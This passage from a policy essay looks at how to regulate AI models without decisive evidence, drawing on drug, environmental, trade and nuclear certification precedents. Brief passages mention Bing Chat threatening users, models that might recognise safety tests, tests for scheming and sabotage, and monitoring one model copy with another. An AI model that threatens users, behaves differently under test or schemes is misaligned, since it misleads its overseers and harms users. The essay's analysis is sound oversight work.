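Taleb and colleagues also treat ruin as an infinite loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. As with Weitzman's infinite losses, this gives no way to choose between options that both carry some chance of ruin. They reply that natural risks are practically zero, because life has survived them for billions of years. But that record provides no evidence about recent human-made dangers, such as an engineered pandemic that a withheld model might have helped to stop.

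Their point that doubt about the forecasts is a reason for more caution is harder to dismiss. Suppose possible outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies three standard deviations below the average, which gives it a chance of about 0.13%. If the forecasters know less than they thought, and the true standard deviation is twice as large, ruin lies only one and a half standard deviations below the average and its chance rises to 6.7%. The chance of an extremely good outcome rises too, but nobody could benefit from it after ruin.

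Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops, which can spread and interbreed with wild plants, but not to small-scale nuclear power, where the harm is better understood and mostly local. Sunstein uses the same crops to show that caution can also do harm, because many people believe that cheaper and healthier food would save lives. A developer can be sure that published model weights will spread and cannot be recalled, while a flawed chatbot at one hospital will harm only that hospital's patients. But knowing that the weights will spread does not establish how much damage they would do. Whether they could lead to ruin depends on what the model can do, which may be what nobody has been able to test.

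### Evidence-based AI policy

AI policy researchers have had much the same argument. In a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments.

The group wants more attention to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that posed by existing tools and models. If a chatbot repeats what a search engine would have found, restricting the chatbot protects nobody. Comparing the risk with and without the model can also show where protection would work better. If most of the danger exists without AI, checking orders at companies that sell biological materials may help more, because it would also stop attackers who don't use AI.

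The answer depends heavily on the baseline used to measure a new model's added risk. If each model raises an attacker's chance of success by 10% over the last one, every release looks minor, but after ten releases the chance is 2.6 times what it was. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 avoids this problem by keeping the baseline fixed. The baseline can also depend on what rivals have released. When two companies hold equally dangerous models, the first to release adds a lot of risk and the second adds almost none, so each has an excuse to release as soon as it expects the other to.

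Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, takes the stricter position that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risks. Under this standard, missing evidence always counts against restriction, even when the study needed would be unethical to run.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity or cause a comparable catastrophe, because these estimates make speculation look precise and cannot be checked against past cases. They prefer policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, an approach similar to robust decision-making. They conclude that poor forecasts weaken the case for drastic measures,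 the opposite of Taleb's conclusion. But they have also argued that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger, which is a forecast open to the same doubts.

### Where the evidence comes from

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that the available evidence is biased, partly because some harms are easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, and testers can easily check that it doesn't, but subtler associations persist and are harder to detect. Unprecedented harms also leave no record until they happen. For example, the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it broke apart during its tenth launch.

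Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice will write down less about danger, and if regulators bear the burden of proof, the missing records benefit the company.

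They also fault the 2024 essay for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had business affiliations, including a senior post at Meta and co-founder roles at AI companies. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them, though the group has since disclosed such ties. The missing disclosures are a good reason to check the essay's argument for convenient omissions, but they don't refute it. The same is true of the comparison Casper and colleagues draw between recent calls for more evidence on AI and a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco. The wording is strikingly similar, but people who ask for more evidence are sometimes right that there is too little.

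Their positive proposal rests on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process regulation limits how they go about it, as a requirement for nutrition labels does. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. For process rules they argue the reverse, because these rules produce the understanding that is missing. They list 15 goals, among them:

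- registering advanced models with the government, including those used only internally;
- reporting on risks, with assessments by independent outsiders;
- monitoring models after release and reporting serious incidents;
- protecting employees who reveal violations.

Casper and colleagues consider these duties light, since large developers have already promised to do many of the same things. They also answer the worry that disclosure will lead to heavier regulation by saying that, if it does, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants policy to follow evidence.

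The proposal works best where the evidence exists but outsiders cannot see it. A reporting duty would not make it ethical to test weapons uplift directly, and a developer could comply fully without learning whether its model can recognise tests. Requiring more tests may also create new dangers, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Process rules therefore do not settle what a developer should do with a model while the evidence is missing.

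### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024, the dispute reached California's governor, Gavin Newsom, through Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. According to Maria Bustamante's account, the state Senate first approved the bill 32 to 1. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, amended it in August after advice from industry, and it then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, writing to Newsom that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

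In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the bill on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialised ones might prove equally dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

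Newsom agreed that California could not afford to wait for a disaster before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, because the bill would mainly have required any developer spending $100 million on a model to write, publish and follow such protocols.

The objection about size does not depend on missing evidence of harm, and if small models are also dangerous, that is at least as good a reason for a wider law as for no law. Casper and colleagues agree that cost and computing power are poor measures of risk, but they think these measures are good enough for process rules, where an error usually leads only to unnecessary paperwork. SB 1047 consisted partly of such rules. Requiring developers to publish a protocol produces information even if the danger turns out to be small, but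 requiring them to put safeguards in place is harder to justify without some evidence that the safeguards are needed.

The demand for empirical analysis had a different weakness, which was that Newsom did not say what the analysis would have to show before he would sign a similar bill. Srivastava and Sah's advice to fix the required confidence beforehand applies to governors as well as to companies, because an opponent of regulation can otherwise keep asking for one more study. However, Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom was working on a science-based analysis of the most advanced models with researchers including Fei-Fei Li, who also co-wrote the 2024 essay on evidence-based policy.

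Meanwhile, developers could continue to release models without the safeguards the bill would have required. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener denied that the bill lacked a basis in evidence and said that industry's voluntary promises were unenforceable. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), welcomed the veto because the bill "would have stifled AI innovation". That was also a prediction, so a consistent demand for evidence would have applied to it too. Newsom had other objections to the bill, so it is unclear from his veto letter whether he would have signed it if the evidence had been better.

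### Facts and the cost of error

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and more research could show how much a given model helps a novice, how often companies leave out unfavourable results, and what a reporting duty costs a small developer. Casper and colleagues regard the cost of registering too many models as practically negligible, while business groups fear that such requirements would harm innovation. A government could learn a good deal about who is right by trying a reporting rule for two years.

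Other disagreements would remain after any such study. Two people can accept the same interval from the virus trial and still differ over whether to restrict the model, because one worries more about an epidemic and the other about medical research that a restriction would prevent. It also matters whether an error can be undone. Legislators can repeal an unnecessary reporting rule, but they cannot recall published weights, and a company that leaves the state because of a bad law may not return. These are judgments about *B* and *L*. A government that presents them as a demand for better science hides the choice it is making.

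The two camps largely agree on what to do first. Casper and colleagues were responding to the 2024 essay, and by July 2025 Bommasani's group was itself recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. The group also acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction.

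Bommasani's group also favours if-then rules, which set out in advance what a government will do if certain evidence appears. People who disagree about whether a model will ever help a novice build a weapon can still agree on how to respond if a trial shows that it does. But a trial may be inconclusive, as the virus trial was, with an interval too wide to show either that the model helps or that it is safe. Legislators therefore also need a rule for inconclusive results, and they have to decide whether the model stays available in the meantime.

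## What do regulators in other fields require when a decisive study cannot be done?

Legislators who need a rule for inconclusive results can borrow from fields that already have one. Researchers cannot ethically infect volunteers with smallpox to test a drug, and engineers cannot observe a dam's effect on a river before it is built. Drug regulators in the United States and Europe, American environmental law and the World Trade Organization (WTO) all have written rules for acting without a decisive study. The rules differ in who may use them, what evidence they accept instead and what they require afterwards.

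### The Animal Rule

A company that wants to sell a drug in the US must normally prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through human trials, that the drug works. For an antidote to nerve gas, that would mean poisoning people or waiting for an attack. So in May 2002 the FDA published regulations, commonly known as the Animal Rule, that allow it to accept proof from animal studies instead.

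Few products qualify for approval under the FDA's Animal Rule. According to FDA's *Animal Rule Summary*, the product must treat or prevent a serious or life-threatening condition caused by a lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substance. Exposing volunteers to the substance must be unethical, studies after an accident or attack must not have been feasible, and the FDA must be unable to approve the product by any other route. FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 17 products, the first approved in February 2003, and most are for anthrax, plague, smallpox or radiation sickness.

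For a product that qualifies, the FDA will rely on animal studies only if they meet four criteria:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the product prevents or reduces it.
- The product works in more than one species expected to respond as people would, or in a single species that researchers understand well enough to predict the human response.
- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people need, generally survival or the prevention of serious illness.
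- Data from animals and people make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

Tecovirimat, an antiviral drug sold as TPOXX, met these criteria, and the FDA approved it for smallpox on 13 July 2018. There were no patients to treat because vaccination had eradicated the disease. The smallpox virus is also difficult to use in animals, according to an FDA fact sheet, so researchers infected monkeys with monkeypox virus and rabbits with rabbitpox virus. The drug blocks a protein that viruses in the smallpox family need to reproduce normally. The main measure in both species was survival, and more than 90% of the monkeys given a sufficient dose survived. A separate trial in 449 people compared the drug with a placebo to check its safety and measure how the body absorbed it.

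The FDA required that human trial. The Animal Rule relaxes only the requirement to prove that a product works, and FDA's *Animal Rule Approvals* confirms that the ordinary safety requirements still apply. If tecovirimat turned out to be useless against smallpox, a patient who took it would be no better off, but the FDA would at least have had direct evidence that the drug was unlikely to hurt them.

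A company that wins approval must also study the product in people if that ever becomes feasible and ethical, and its application must include a plan for doing so. It must accept restrictions on use if the FDA considers them necessary for safety. It must tell patients, before they receive the product if possible, that the approval rests on animal studies alone. The FDA label for TPOXX states that nobody has determined how well it works against smallpox in humans. Label text reprinted by CenterWatch, a clinical trials information service, adds that survival rates in animals may not predict survival in patients.

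### Exceptional circumstances in the EU

The European Union has a broader exception. *Article 22* of its directive on medicines for human use allows regulators to authorise a medicine "in exceptional circumstances" without comprehensive data on either efficacy or safety. EMA's *Exceptional circumstances*, a short definition from the European Medicines Agency, gives three acceptable grounds:

- the condition is rare;
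- full information is impossible to collect;
- collecting it would be unethical.

The applicant has to prove that it cannot supply the data, and its reasons must be "objective" and "verifiable". The delay that a trial would cause to a launch is not an accepted reason, and official status as a medicine for a rare disease isn't enough either. An EMA guideline treats that status as a separate matter and tells companies to raise their inability to provide data as early as possible, so that the agency has a chance to suggest a feasible study they have overlooked.

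The authorisation comes with conditions, particularly on safety, reporting incidents and responding to them. Regulators reassess these conditions every year, and the medicine stays on the market only if it passes the review. This differs from an approval that requires the company to complete its trials later, because nobody assumes that the missing data will arrive.

### What happened when human trials became possible

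The EU authorised tecovirimat in this way, but for more diseases than the FDA had. Besides smallpox, the authorisation covered mpox, cowpox and complications of smallpox vaccination. According to EMA, the evidence of benefit came from four studies in monkeys and two in rabbits.

A trial on people with mpox was conceivable at the time, but difficult. *Effects of Treatment Delay on Efficacy of Tecovirimat*, one of the monkey studies, noted that human outbreaks were infrequent and occurred where a well-controlled trial would be hard to run. Mpox then spread internationally, the World Health Organization declared two global emergencies, and researchers ran four randomised trials, one in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Cases were easier to find by then, but the trials also depended on governments and funders deciding that the question was urgent.

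The drug failed in all four trials. EMA's *Tecovirimat SIGA* reports that it did not heal patients' skin lesions faster, relieve pain better or clear the virus sooner than a placebo. After a ten-month review, the European Commission withdrew the authorisation for mpox on 29 May 2026 and left the other authorised uses in place.

These results do not directly contradict the monkey studies. Researchers had infected the monkeys with a dose that killed every untreated animal, and measured survival. Most people recover from mpox, and so few died in the Congolese trial that it could not have detected a survival benefit. The patients were also treated later. In the monkeys, 83% survived when treatment began four days after infection, compared with 50% when it began after six days. The patients started treatment on average six to nine days after their symptoms appeared, and symptoms appear some days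 after infection. EMA considers it plausible that the drug came too late to help them.

That explanation may be right, although the Congolese trial found no clear benefit even in patients who had had symptoms for a week or less. Those patients may still have started treatment too late, and none of the four trials randomly assigned people to early or late treatment. The animal studies met a demanding standard and used the virus that causes mpox, but they did not predict the results in patients who received the drug. A proxy can be accurate for the conditions it reproduces and still fail to predict how a product will perform when people use it.

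EMA kept the smallpox authorisation because smallpox would take a different course and doctors would use the drug in different circumstances. With no human data on smallpox, the agency still considered the animal evidence relevant. The review found no new safety concerns, so keeping the drug does little direct harm even if it doesn't work. The decision is defensible because withdrawing a drug that works could lead to deaths in an outbreak. It would be much harder to defend if the drug were dangerous.

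### Stating what an agency does not know

Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before deciding on them, and to publish the assessment in an environmental impact statement. An agency planning an offshore oil lease may not know how the local fish would respond to a spill, and may have no way to find out.

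From 1986, a regulation told agencies what to do about this. Under the Council on Environmental Quality's *Incomplete or unavailable information*, issued by the White House body that oversees NEPA, an agency had to disclose any such gap. If the information concerned significant harm that was reasonably foreseeable, and was essential to a reasoned choice between the alternatives, the agency had to obtain it unless the overall cost was "exorbitant". If the cost was exorbitant, or nobody knew how to get the information, the impact statement had to include four things:

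- a statement that the information was incomplete or unavailable;
- an explanation of why it mattered to assessing the harm;
- a summary of the existing credible scientific evidence;
- the agency's own assessment of the harm, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

In the Federal Register (1986), where the US government publishes its regulations, the council explained that agencies could count delay and staff time as costs, as well as money. The council had proposed a softer duty to make "reasonable efforts". Critics of the proposal argued that the word "exorbitant" set a high bar on purpose, because agencies were reluctant to look for information, and the council kept the word.

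It also wrote that agencies did not have to weigh the cost of a study against the severity of the possible harm. This differs from a value-of-information analysis, in which the value of a study depends on how much is at stake. Leaving severity out stops an agency from avoiding a cheap study by arguing in advance that the harm will be small. But it would also allow an agency to reject a study as too expensive without asking whether the danger justified the expense.

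The 1986 rule replaced a 1978 rule that required an agency going ahead without essential information to describe the worst case and indicate how likely it was. For an oil port, the worst case might be a tanker losing its entire cargo in the worst possible weather. The council concluded that this requirement could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". A critic could usually imagine a worse case than the one the agency had described.

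The 1986 rule still required agencies to consider low-probability catastrophes, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it wasn't "pure conjecture". Agencies also had to disclose responsible opposing views that met the same scientific standard. In 1983, the council had proposed guidance that would have applied the earlier rule only to harms that reached some minimum probability, but it withdrew the proposal after some commentators warned that this would weaken the analysis of improbable but severe harms.

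The filter was therefore the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. This sensibly excludes fantasies, but it works less well for a danger with no precedent, where people may disagree about whether the supporting theory is science or conjecture, as critics and defenders of AI risk estimates do.

Under the 1986 rule, an agency that had made its four statements could still approve the project, even if it had reported a serious danger. The 1978 rule had required agencies to weigh the need for the action against the risk while preparing the impact statement, but the council moved that weighing to the later decision. The 1986 rule therefore mainly required agencies to look for evidence and be honest about what was missing.

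### What remains of the environmental rule

The rule is no longer in force as a general regulation. *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026), by the law firm Venable, traces the change to two events. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding regulations under NEPA. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the council to rescind them. The council did so in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), effective 11 April 2025, citing the order and its own doubts about its authority. It confirmed the removal in a final rule of the same title on 8 January 2026.

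None of this was a criticism of how the rule handled missing evidence. The act itself still applies, and according to Pillsbury, another law firm, agencies now carry it out mainly under their own procedures.

NASA's *Integrity and completeness of information* (1 July 2026), for example, says the agency will undertake new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and time frame are "not unreasonable". This lets NASA decline research more easily than if the cost had to be "exorbitant". If the information is unavailable at a reasonable cost, or nobody knows how to get it, NASA will say that it is lacking. The provision keeps only this statement and drops the other three, so a reader may learn that something is unknown without learning why it matters or what the existing evidence suggests.

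NASA's version will save work on routine projects, but an agency can admit a gap by repeating the same sentence in every document. The 1986 version required the agency to consider the consequences of the gap, which would be more useful to someone deciding whether to go ahead.

### Provisional restrictions in trade law

The rules for drugs and public works mostly cover proceeding without full evidence, while the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers restricting something on thin evidence. It applies to measures that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as contaminated food and pests. A country must normally base such a measure on a risk assessment and may not keep it without sufficient scientific evidence, because otherwise it could invent a danger to keep out foreign competitors.

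Article 5.7 of the treaty makes room for caution. Lang (2008), in *Provisional measures under Article 5.7 of the WTO's Agreement*, sets out the four conditions that WTO tribunals have found in it:

- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the country bases its measure on the pertinent information available;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective risk assessment;
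- it reviews the measure within a reasonable period of time.

The last two conditions decided a dispute between the US and Japan. Japan banned apples, cherries, walnuts and several other products to keep out the codling moth, a pest that damages fruit. An exporting country could have the ban lifted for one variety of apple by proving that a treatment, typically fumigation and cold storage, protected Japan as well as the ban did. It then had to test the treatment again for each additional variety. The US argued that no evidence suggested the treatment worked differently on different varieties.

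Japan replied that the testing requirement, which had been in force for 48 years, was at least a valid provisional measure under Article 5.7. The tribunal that first heard the case rejected this because Japan had neither sought the missing information nor reviewed the requirement in reasonable time. It did not need to decide whether the evidence was insufficient. In 1999, the WTO's Appellate Body agreed and held that a country must meet all four of the article's conditions. Japan lost the article's protection for failing to do research, whatever the merits of its original concern.

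Lang thinks this consequence is wrong. He argues that if a country had good reason to impose a restriction but failed to do the research, it should be ordered to do the research and allowed to keep the restriction in the meantime. Striking the restriction down would expose the public to a possibly real danger because officials neglected their duties. But under Lang's solution, a country that wants to shut out foreign apples may accept the penalty for not doing the research and keep its ban. Whether it is worse to lift a needed restriction or to keep an unneeded one depends on whether the feared harm can be undone. A moth that has established itself in Japan may be impossible to remove, whereas exporters can resume sales once a ban ends.

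Countries have also found it hard to satisfy the first condition. Six European countries had banned genetically modified products that the EU's own scientific committees had found safe. The countries considered those findings unconvincing. In 2006, a WTO tribunal ruled that there was enough evidence in every instance for an adequate risk assessment, so Article 5.7 did not apply. Vecchione (2012), in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, argues that this puts governments in an almost impossible position, because they must produce evidence that the evidence is insufficient. She found that no state had yet succeeded in invoking the precautionary principle before the WTO.

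The ruling is defensible because evidence can be sufficient for a risk assessment even if the assessment ends in considerable uncertainty. Without some such test, any government could call any study unconvincing. However, Lang argues that Article 5.7 should remain available if officials discover serious limitations in an earlier assessment, if new evidence appears, or if someone identifies a risk that nobody had considered. AI developers need a similar option when they clear a model and then learn that it could recognise the tests.

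### How American courts review a decision made on thin evidence

A rule about missing evidence is of little use unless someone can check whether the agency followed it. In the US, people harmed by an agency's decision can challenge it in court, and judges will overturn the decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Three Supreme Court decisions explain what this standard means when the evidence is incomplete.

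In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to cancel a car safety rule before it took effect. The rule required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fasten automatically. Carmakers planned to install automatic belts in nearly all their cars, and drivers could detach most of these belts. The agency said it could no longer predict that the rule would make people much safer. The Court objected that the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone, and had overlooked the likelihood that many people who forget to fasten an ordinary belt would leave an automatic one attached.

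The Court accepted that regulators must often act under uncertainty, but held that an agency can't justify a decision just by saying that the effects are uncertain. The agency has to explain the evidence it does have, connect that evidence to its choice, and normally say why it is acting before looking for more. The agency in this case was removing a protection, so the duty to explain applies to removing regulations as well as imposing them.

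In the same month, by contrast, the Court ruled for the agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. No permanent store existed, so nobody could test the assumption. The Court upheld it because the commission had openly considered the uncertainty and used the assumption for a limited purpose, alongside other, deliberately pessimistic estimates. It added that judges should be most deferential when an expert agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

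*FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021) concerned limits on how many newspapers and broadcasting stations one company could own in an area. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relaxed these limits, predicting that this was unlikely to reduce ownership by women and minorities. It had acknowledged gaps in its data and asked the public for better data, but received little. A lower court wanted stronger evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that federal law places no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies.

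Courts had taken a similar approach in environmental cases, called the "rule of reason". The 1986 Federal Register notice quotes a 1973 ruling that an agency doesn't have to "foresee the unforeseeable", but can't refuse to assess a project just because that requires some forecasting.

The courts therefore judge an agency's reasoning more than the strength of its evidence. An agency with little data can win if it discloses the gaps and explains its prediction, and an agency can lose despite having more data if it ignores an obvious alternative. This is a modest safeguard, because a careful explanation may still be wrong and under *Prometheus* an agency has little reason to pay for a study that might contradict its plans unless another law requires one.

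These cases would matter if a government agency restricted an AI model or lifted such a restriction. They do not apply when a private company decides to release one, because this particular duty to give reasons applies to agencies. A developer may therefore publish no explanation and face no challenge of this kind.

### How far the pattern carries to AI

The four written rules have much in common despite their different purposes.

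| Rule | Who may use it | What they must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal Rule | Companies with a product against a lethal or disabling substance that nobody can ethically test on people | Efficacy in animals, under four criteria, and safety in people | Human studies if they become possible, restrictions if needed, and a notice to patients |
| Exceptional circumstances | Companies that cannot provide full data on a medicine | A verifiable reason on one of three grounds | Conditions on the medicine and an annual reassessment |
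| Environmental rule of 1986 | Federal agencies planning a project | That the missing information is too costly or unobtainable, with an assessment based on what is known | The agency may proceed |
| Article 5.7 | Countries restricting trade to protect health | That evidence is insufficient and the measure rests on what is available | A search for better evidence and a timely review |

Each of these rules requires whoever relies on it to establish that the evidence is missing and to use the best evidence that remains. All except the environmental rule also require them to revisit the question later.

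The requirement that a company prove it can't do a study would be the easiest part to apply to AI. The FDA and EMA examine a company's reasons before approving its product, whereas an AI developer usually decides for itself that a study can't be done. An outside body could accept that testing weapons uplift on novices is unethical but reject a claim that there was no time to finish an ordinary evaluation. It would need to know enough about the available methods to judge such claims.

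The drug rules transfer less well to AI, partly because the missing evidence is different. The Animal Rule accepts indirect evidence of a drug's benefits but still requires direct evidence of its safety. AI developers have roughly the opposite problem, since they can show directly that a model writes useful software but can't test its danger. The Animal Rule therefore doesn't justify releasing a possibly dangerous model without direct evidence of safety. The EU's exception is a closer precedent because it also covers incomplete safety data, but it applies to medicines that doctors give to patients who stand to benefit. A novice who got a model's help with a pathogen would mostly endanger people who had never used the model.

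These drug rules also depend on the drug having a narrow use. Tecovirimat treats one family of viruses at a set dose, yet a difference of a few days in when patients received it may explain why it failed. People use a general-purpose AI model for thousands of tasks, and evidence about one task may reveal little about another. A developer can make its model more comparable to a drug by limiting who uses it and for what, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer then needs evidence about that limited use and about the chance that those limits fail.

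Relying on substitute evidence also assumes that someone understands the mechanism. Researchers knew which viral protein tecovirimat blocks, so they had reason to expect that it might work in people as it had in monkeys. Engineers who certify aircraft or maintain nuclear weapons without full tests can likewise rely on well-established physics. For AI misuse, the harmless-virus trial is a partial equivalent, because experts know the steps involved in making a virus. A multiple-choice biology test would probably fail the FDA's third criterion, because a high score is not clearly related to success in a laboratory.

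There is no comparable account of why a model behaves well. If a model declines to sabotage research in a test, nobody can yet say with confidence whether the same process would lead it to decline in real use. Tests for scheming would therefore not meet the FDA's first criterion for replacing direct evidence, while tests for misuse might. The comparison supports treating the two dangers separately, even when the same model poses both.

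Finally, the rules depend on a regulator that can reverse its decisions quickly enough. The European Commission could end the use of tecovirimat for mpox because manufacturers and doctors had to comply. A government could order a company to switch off a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not one whose weights are already public. The tecovirimat review took ten months, which was tolerable for a drug with no new safety concerns. A model could do serious damage in much less time, and its developer might replace it before the review was over.

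A rule like Article 5.7 would be harder to apply to a provisional restriction on an AI model, because the developer wants the restriction lifted and holds much of the evidence. A country that bans apples can study the moth itself. It would be reasonable to require a government to keep looking for evidence and to review its restriction by a fixed date, so that a temporary measure doesn't last 48 years. But if the restriction lapsed whenever the government failed to obtain better evidence, the developer could gain by withholding it. The developer would therefore need to be required to supply the evidence, and the time limit should not run while it refuses.

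## What can stand in for a test that cannot be run?

Drug regulators accept animal studies in place of human trials only if scientists understand how the drug works. When engineers can't run a decisive test, they can instead measure how far a system is from failing, check how its makers built it, or make a reasoned argument that it is safe.

### Margins in place of nuclear tests

The United States has not tested a nuclear warhead since 1992, but the government must still establish every year that its warheads are safe and would work. Engineers can test many parts separately, such as the firing circuits. But they cannot test some portions of the nuclear explosive without a nuclear explosion, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the office that audits federal programmes for Congress.

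In 2001, the Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos weapons laboratories began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Experts list the critical steps in a nuclear explosion and the ways each could fail. For each item, they estimate the margin *M*, which is the distance between the warhead's expected performance and the point of failure, and the uncertainty *U*, which is how far wrong that margin could be. The laboratories' standard is that *M*/*U* must be well above 1 for every critical item (Goodwin and Juzaitis, *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, 2006).

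Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), in *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, explain the idea with a petrol engine. They were reviewing the method for JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government. A strong enough spark ignites the fuel, and a slightly weaker one does nothing, so the engineer needs to know how far the spark is from that cliff. Suppose the best estimate of the spark's energy, *V*, is 50 millijoules, and the best estimate of the energy needed, *T*, is 20. Then

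*M* = *V* − *T* = 50 − 20 = 30.

If the spark could be 8 millijoules weaker than estimated and the fuel could need 4 more, *U* is 8 + 4 = 12 and *M*/*U* is 2.5. Even the weakest credible spark (42 millijoules) exceeds the most the fuel could credibly need (24 millijoules). If the spark plug wears until it delivers only 35 millijoules, *M* falls to 15 and the ratio to 1.25. The engineer can then raise the ratio by fitting a new plug, which increases *M*, or by taking better measurements, which reduces *U*.

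The meaning of a ratio of 1.25 depends on conventions that the laboratories had not settled. If the two errors are independent, an engineer might combine them as √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9 instead of adding them, which raises the ratio for the worn plug to 1.7. GAO found that the two laboratories calculated and combined uncertainties differently, and that their standard did not define how far above 1 the ratio had to be. The National Research Council's *Use of the QMU Methodology*, part of a 2009 review requested by Congress, adds that the laboratories had no agreed rule on whether *U* meant one standard deviation or two. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.25 means an 11% chance of failure if *U* is one standard deviation and 0.6% if it is two.

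The reviewers nevertheless supported the method. Eardley and colleagues called it highly promising but unfinished. They reported that most of the failure modes studied had ratios between 2 and 10, and that the laboratories were redesigning one component whose ratio was too low. By 2009, the National Research Council considered the method sound and valuable, though it said experts would still have to make many of the judgments.

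Those judgments rest on about a thousand past test explosions. The laboratories' computer simulations of warheads include four adjustable parameters for processes that nobody understands in detail. Scientists set these parameters to match the results of those tests, so the simulations are most reliable for warheads similar to those already tested. The National Research Council concluded that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a test if it was close enough to tested ones. Deciding what counts as close enough again depended largely on expert judgment.

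Eardley and colleagues found the test record too limited for ordinary statistics, but they used it to assess the experts. After informal discussions with laboratory staff, they estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or roughly 2%, had results that confounded the people who planned them. (GAO puts the number of tests at about 1,000.) By comparison, NASA had once put the chance of a fatal space shuttle crash at one in 100,000, when the true rate was between one and two in a hundred.

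A high ratio also does not protect against a failure missing from the list. Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote that history suggested a major surprise in the stockpile every few years. They recommended "red teams", separate groups with the authority to question everything the designers had done and to do their own work.

The annual certifications have continued. Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that the admiral nominated to command the country's nuclear forces endorsed the 2025–2026 certification. President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests in October 2025. But *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, from the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the US energy secretary as telling the Senate in May 2026 that any reason for explosive tests would be political. According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer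 test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*, the US government has not said clearly whether such tests will resume.

An AI developer could apply the same method by treating a capability threshold as the cliff. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate at exploiting a certain type of software flaw, and a model succeeds 5% of the time. The margin, *M*, is 45 percentage points. But when another team gave GPT-4 Turbo better tools, its success rate on such flaws rose from 5% to 71%. If *U* has to allow for a rise of 66 points, *M*/*U* is only about 0.7. Developers build margins like this into their pass marks as safety buffers, but the buffers are reassuring only if the developer can also defend an estimate of *U*.

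The National Research Council also distinguishes two meanings of 90% reliability. If one warhead in ten is faulty, using two raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. But if there is a 10% chance that the whole design is faulty, using a second warhead leaves the chance at 90%. Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so a doubt about one copy usually applies to all of them. A developer that uses a second copy to monitor the first should not count it as an independent check.

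### Checking how aircraft software was made

Testing whether critical aviation software meets the failure rate that authorities want would take far too long, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Authorities rely instead on guidance called DO-178B, which the industry agreed on in 1992, and on its successor, DO-178C. Engineers first work out what would happen if the software failed. The worse the consequences, the more steps the developer must complete and document, such as writing requirements, reviewing the code and testing it against the requirements. The authority accepts the software based on how the developer built and checked it.

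Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini have long criticised this approach. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) sums it up as demanding a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can prove it, accepting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They admit that some have called this a caricature. They object that good practice may reduce the number of faults, but nobody can convert it into a failure rate, and there is little hard evidence of how well the recommended practices work. They would prefer an authority that can't show software meets the requirement to set a weaker one openly and treat the decision as a social and political choice about acceptable risk.

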